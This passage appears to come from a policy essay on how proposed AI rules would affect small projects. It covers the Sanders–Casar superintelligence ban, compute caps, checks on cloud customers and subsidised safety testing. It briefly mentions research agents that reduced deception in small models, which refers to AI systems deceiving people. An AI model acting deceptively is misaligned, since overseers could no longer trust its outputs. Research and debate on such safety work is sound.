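Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would then need federal approval before release. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

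*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar of their bill, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An AGI at about human level might therefore fall outside this second definition.

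It would probably not escape the bill's separate ban on "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The magazine, which opposes the bill, argues that leading models already have some of these traits by the sponsors' own description. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

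This proposal would reach further into small projects than any of the others. The thirty-person laboratory would probably have to stop, and its investors could be liable for funding it. The hobbyist could break the law just by keeping a downloaded model that can do AI research. But police would struggle to find a model on a home computer, and people might not recognise a precursor trait in the ten-person team's program until very late.

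A ban would seriously hinder ordinary research. Karpathy's autoresearch automates a small part of AI research, so a student who ran it might need a lawyer. The agents that cheaply reduced deception in small models at Anthropic also do AI research, and banning them would take away one of the few kinds of safety work that a poor team can afford. A developer who discovered a banned trait might also delete the evidence unless the law protected people who reported it.

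The bill has not become law, and President Trump has said that the United States will encourage superintelligence. Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. That would leave more ordinary work unaffected, though how much would depend on whether it covered a student's experiments with a tiny model.

### Compute caps and checks on cloud customers

A legal cap on training compute could stop the thirty-person laboratory. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for example, would prohibit any run that cost more than about $2 million at the H100 prices above. It would not affect the hobbyist or the ten-person team. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the techniques he studied, which suggests that research on new methods would continue.

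To catch the team, the cap would have to be below 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Renting ten chips for ten weeks costs only about $50,000, so a cap that low would also stop many university experiments. Puri found the same problem when comparing the simulated campaigns with everyday uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls. Every legitimate use took more compute than any of the campaigns. The compute for one typical biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

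Cloud providers could instead check who their customers are and report unusually large orders, much as banks report suspicious payments. These checks would identify a laboratory that rented thousands of chips, and the authorities would know whom to call if a program had to be shut down. But the checks would miss anyone who used their own hardware, including a hobbyist with a gaming card. Orders for ten chips are too common to stand out, and a careful customer could split a larger order among several providers.

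For honest researchers, the burden would be mostly paperwork and some loss of privacy. It would grow sharply if providers refused customers whom they found hard to verify, such as an anonymous volunteer project or a student in a country under sanctions. The US government already has a related concern about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. That rule covers access to American chips and would not help anyone judge whether a small team in California was being careful.

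### Shared and subsidised testing

Publicly funded testing deals most directly with a shortage of money. Testing all 72 projects in the 2020 survey at $20,000 each would cost $1.44 million, less than 1% of the cost of one training run at California's threshold. A shared testing centre could also employ specialists and maintain secure computers that no small team could afford alone.

The main American proposal for public testing does not target small projects. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a Senate bill that would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid the release of advanced systems that did not comply. The bill covers only models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, whose developers can usually pay for tests themselves. The EU does more for small companies. Its AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under official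 supervision. Small companies can normally use these for free. The sandboxes are designed mainly to help companies comply with the Act, so they would need extra expertise to look for catastrophic risks.

Voluntary testing would mostly attract people who already care about safety. It would miss a team that wanted to keep its method secret or regarded safety concerns as nonsense, as four projects in the 2020 survey did. Ordinary researchers would lose very little, since they could decline. More teams might take part if the tests were quick and confidential and a good result helped them raise money.

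If the legislature provides funding, SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to widen access to computing resources. Cheap compute would help small teams test their models, but also train more capable ones. CalCompute's operators could require a safety test before granting large amounts of compute, which would give them some influence over teams that now have almost no legal duties.
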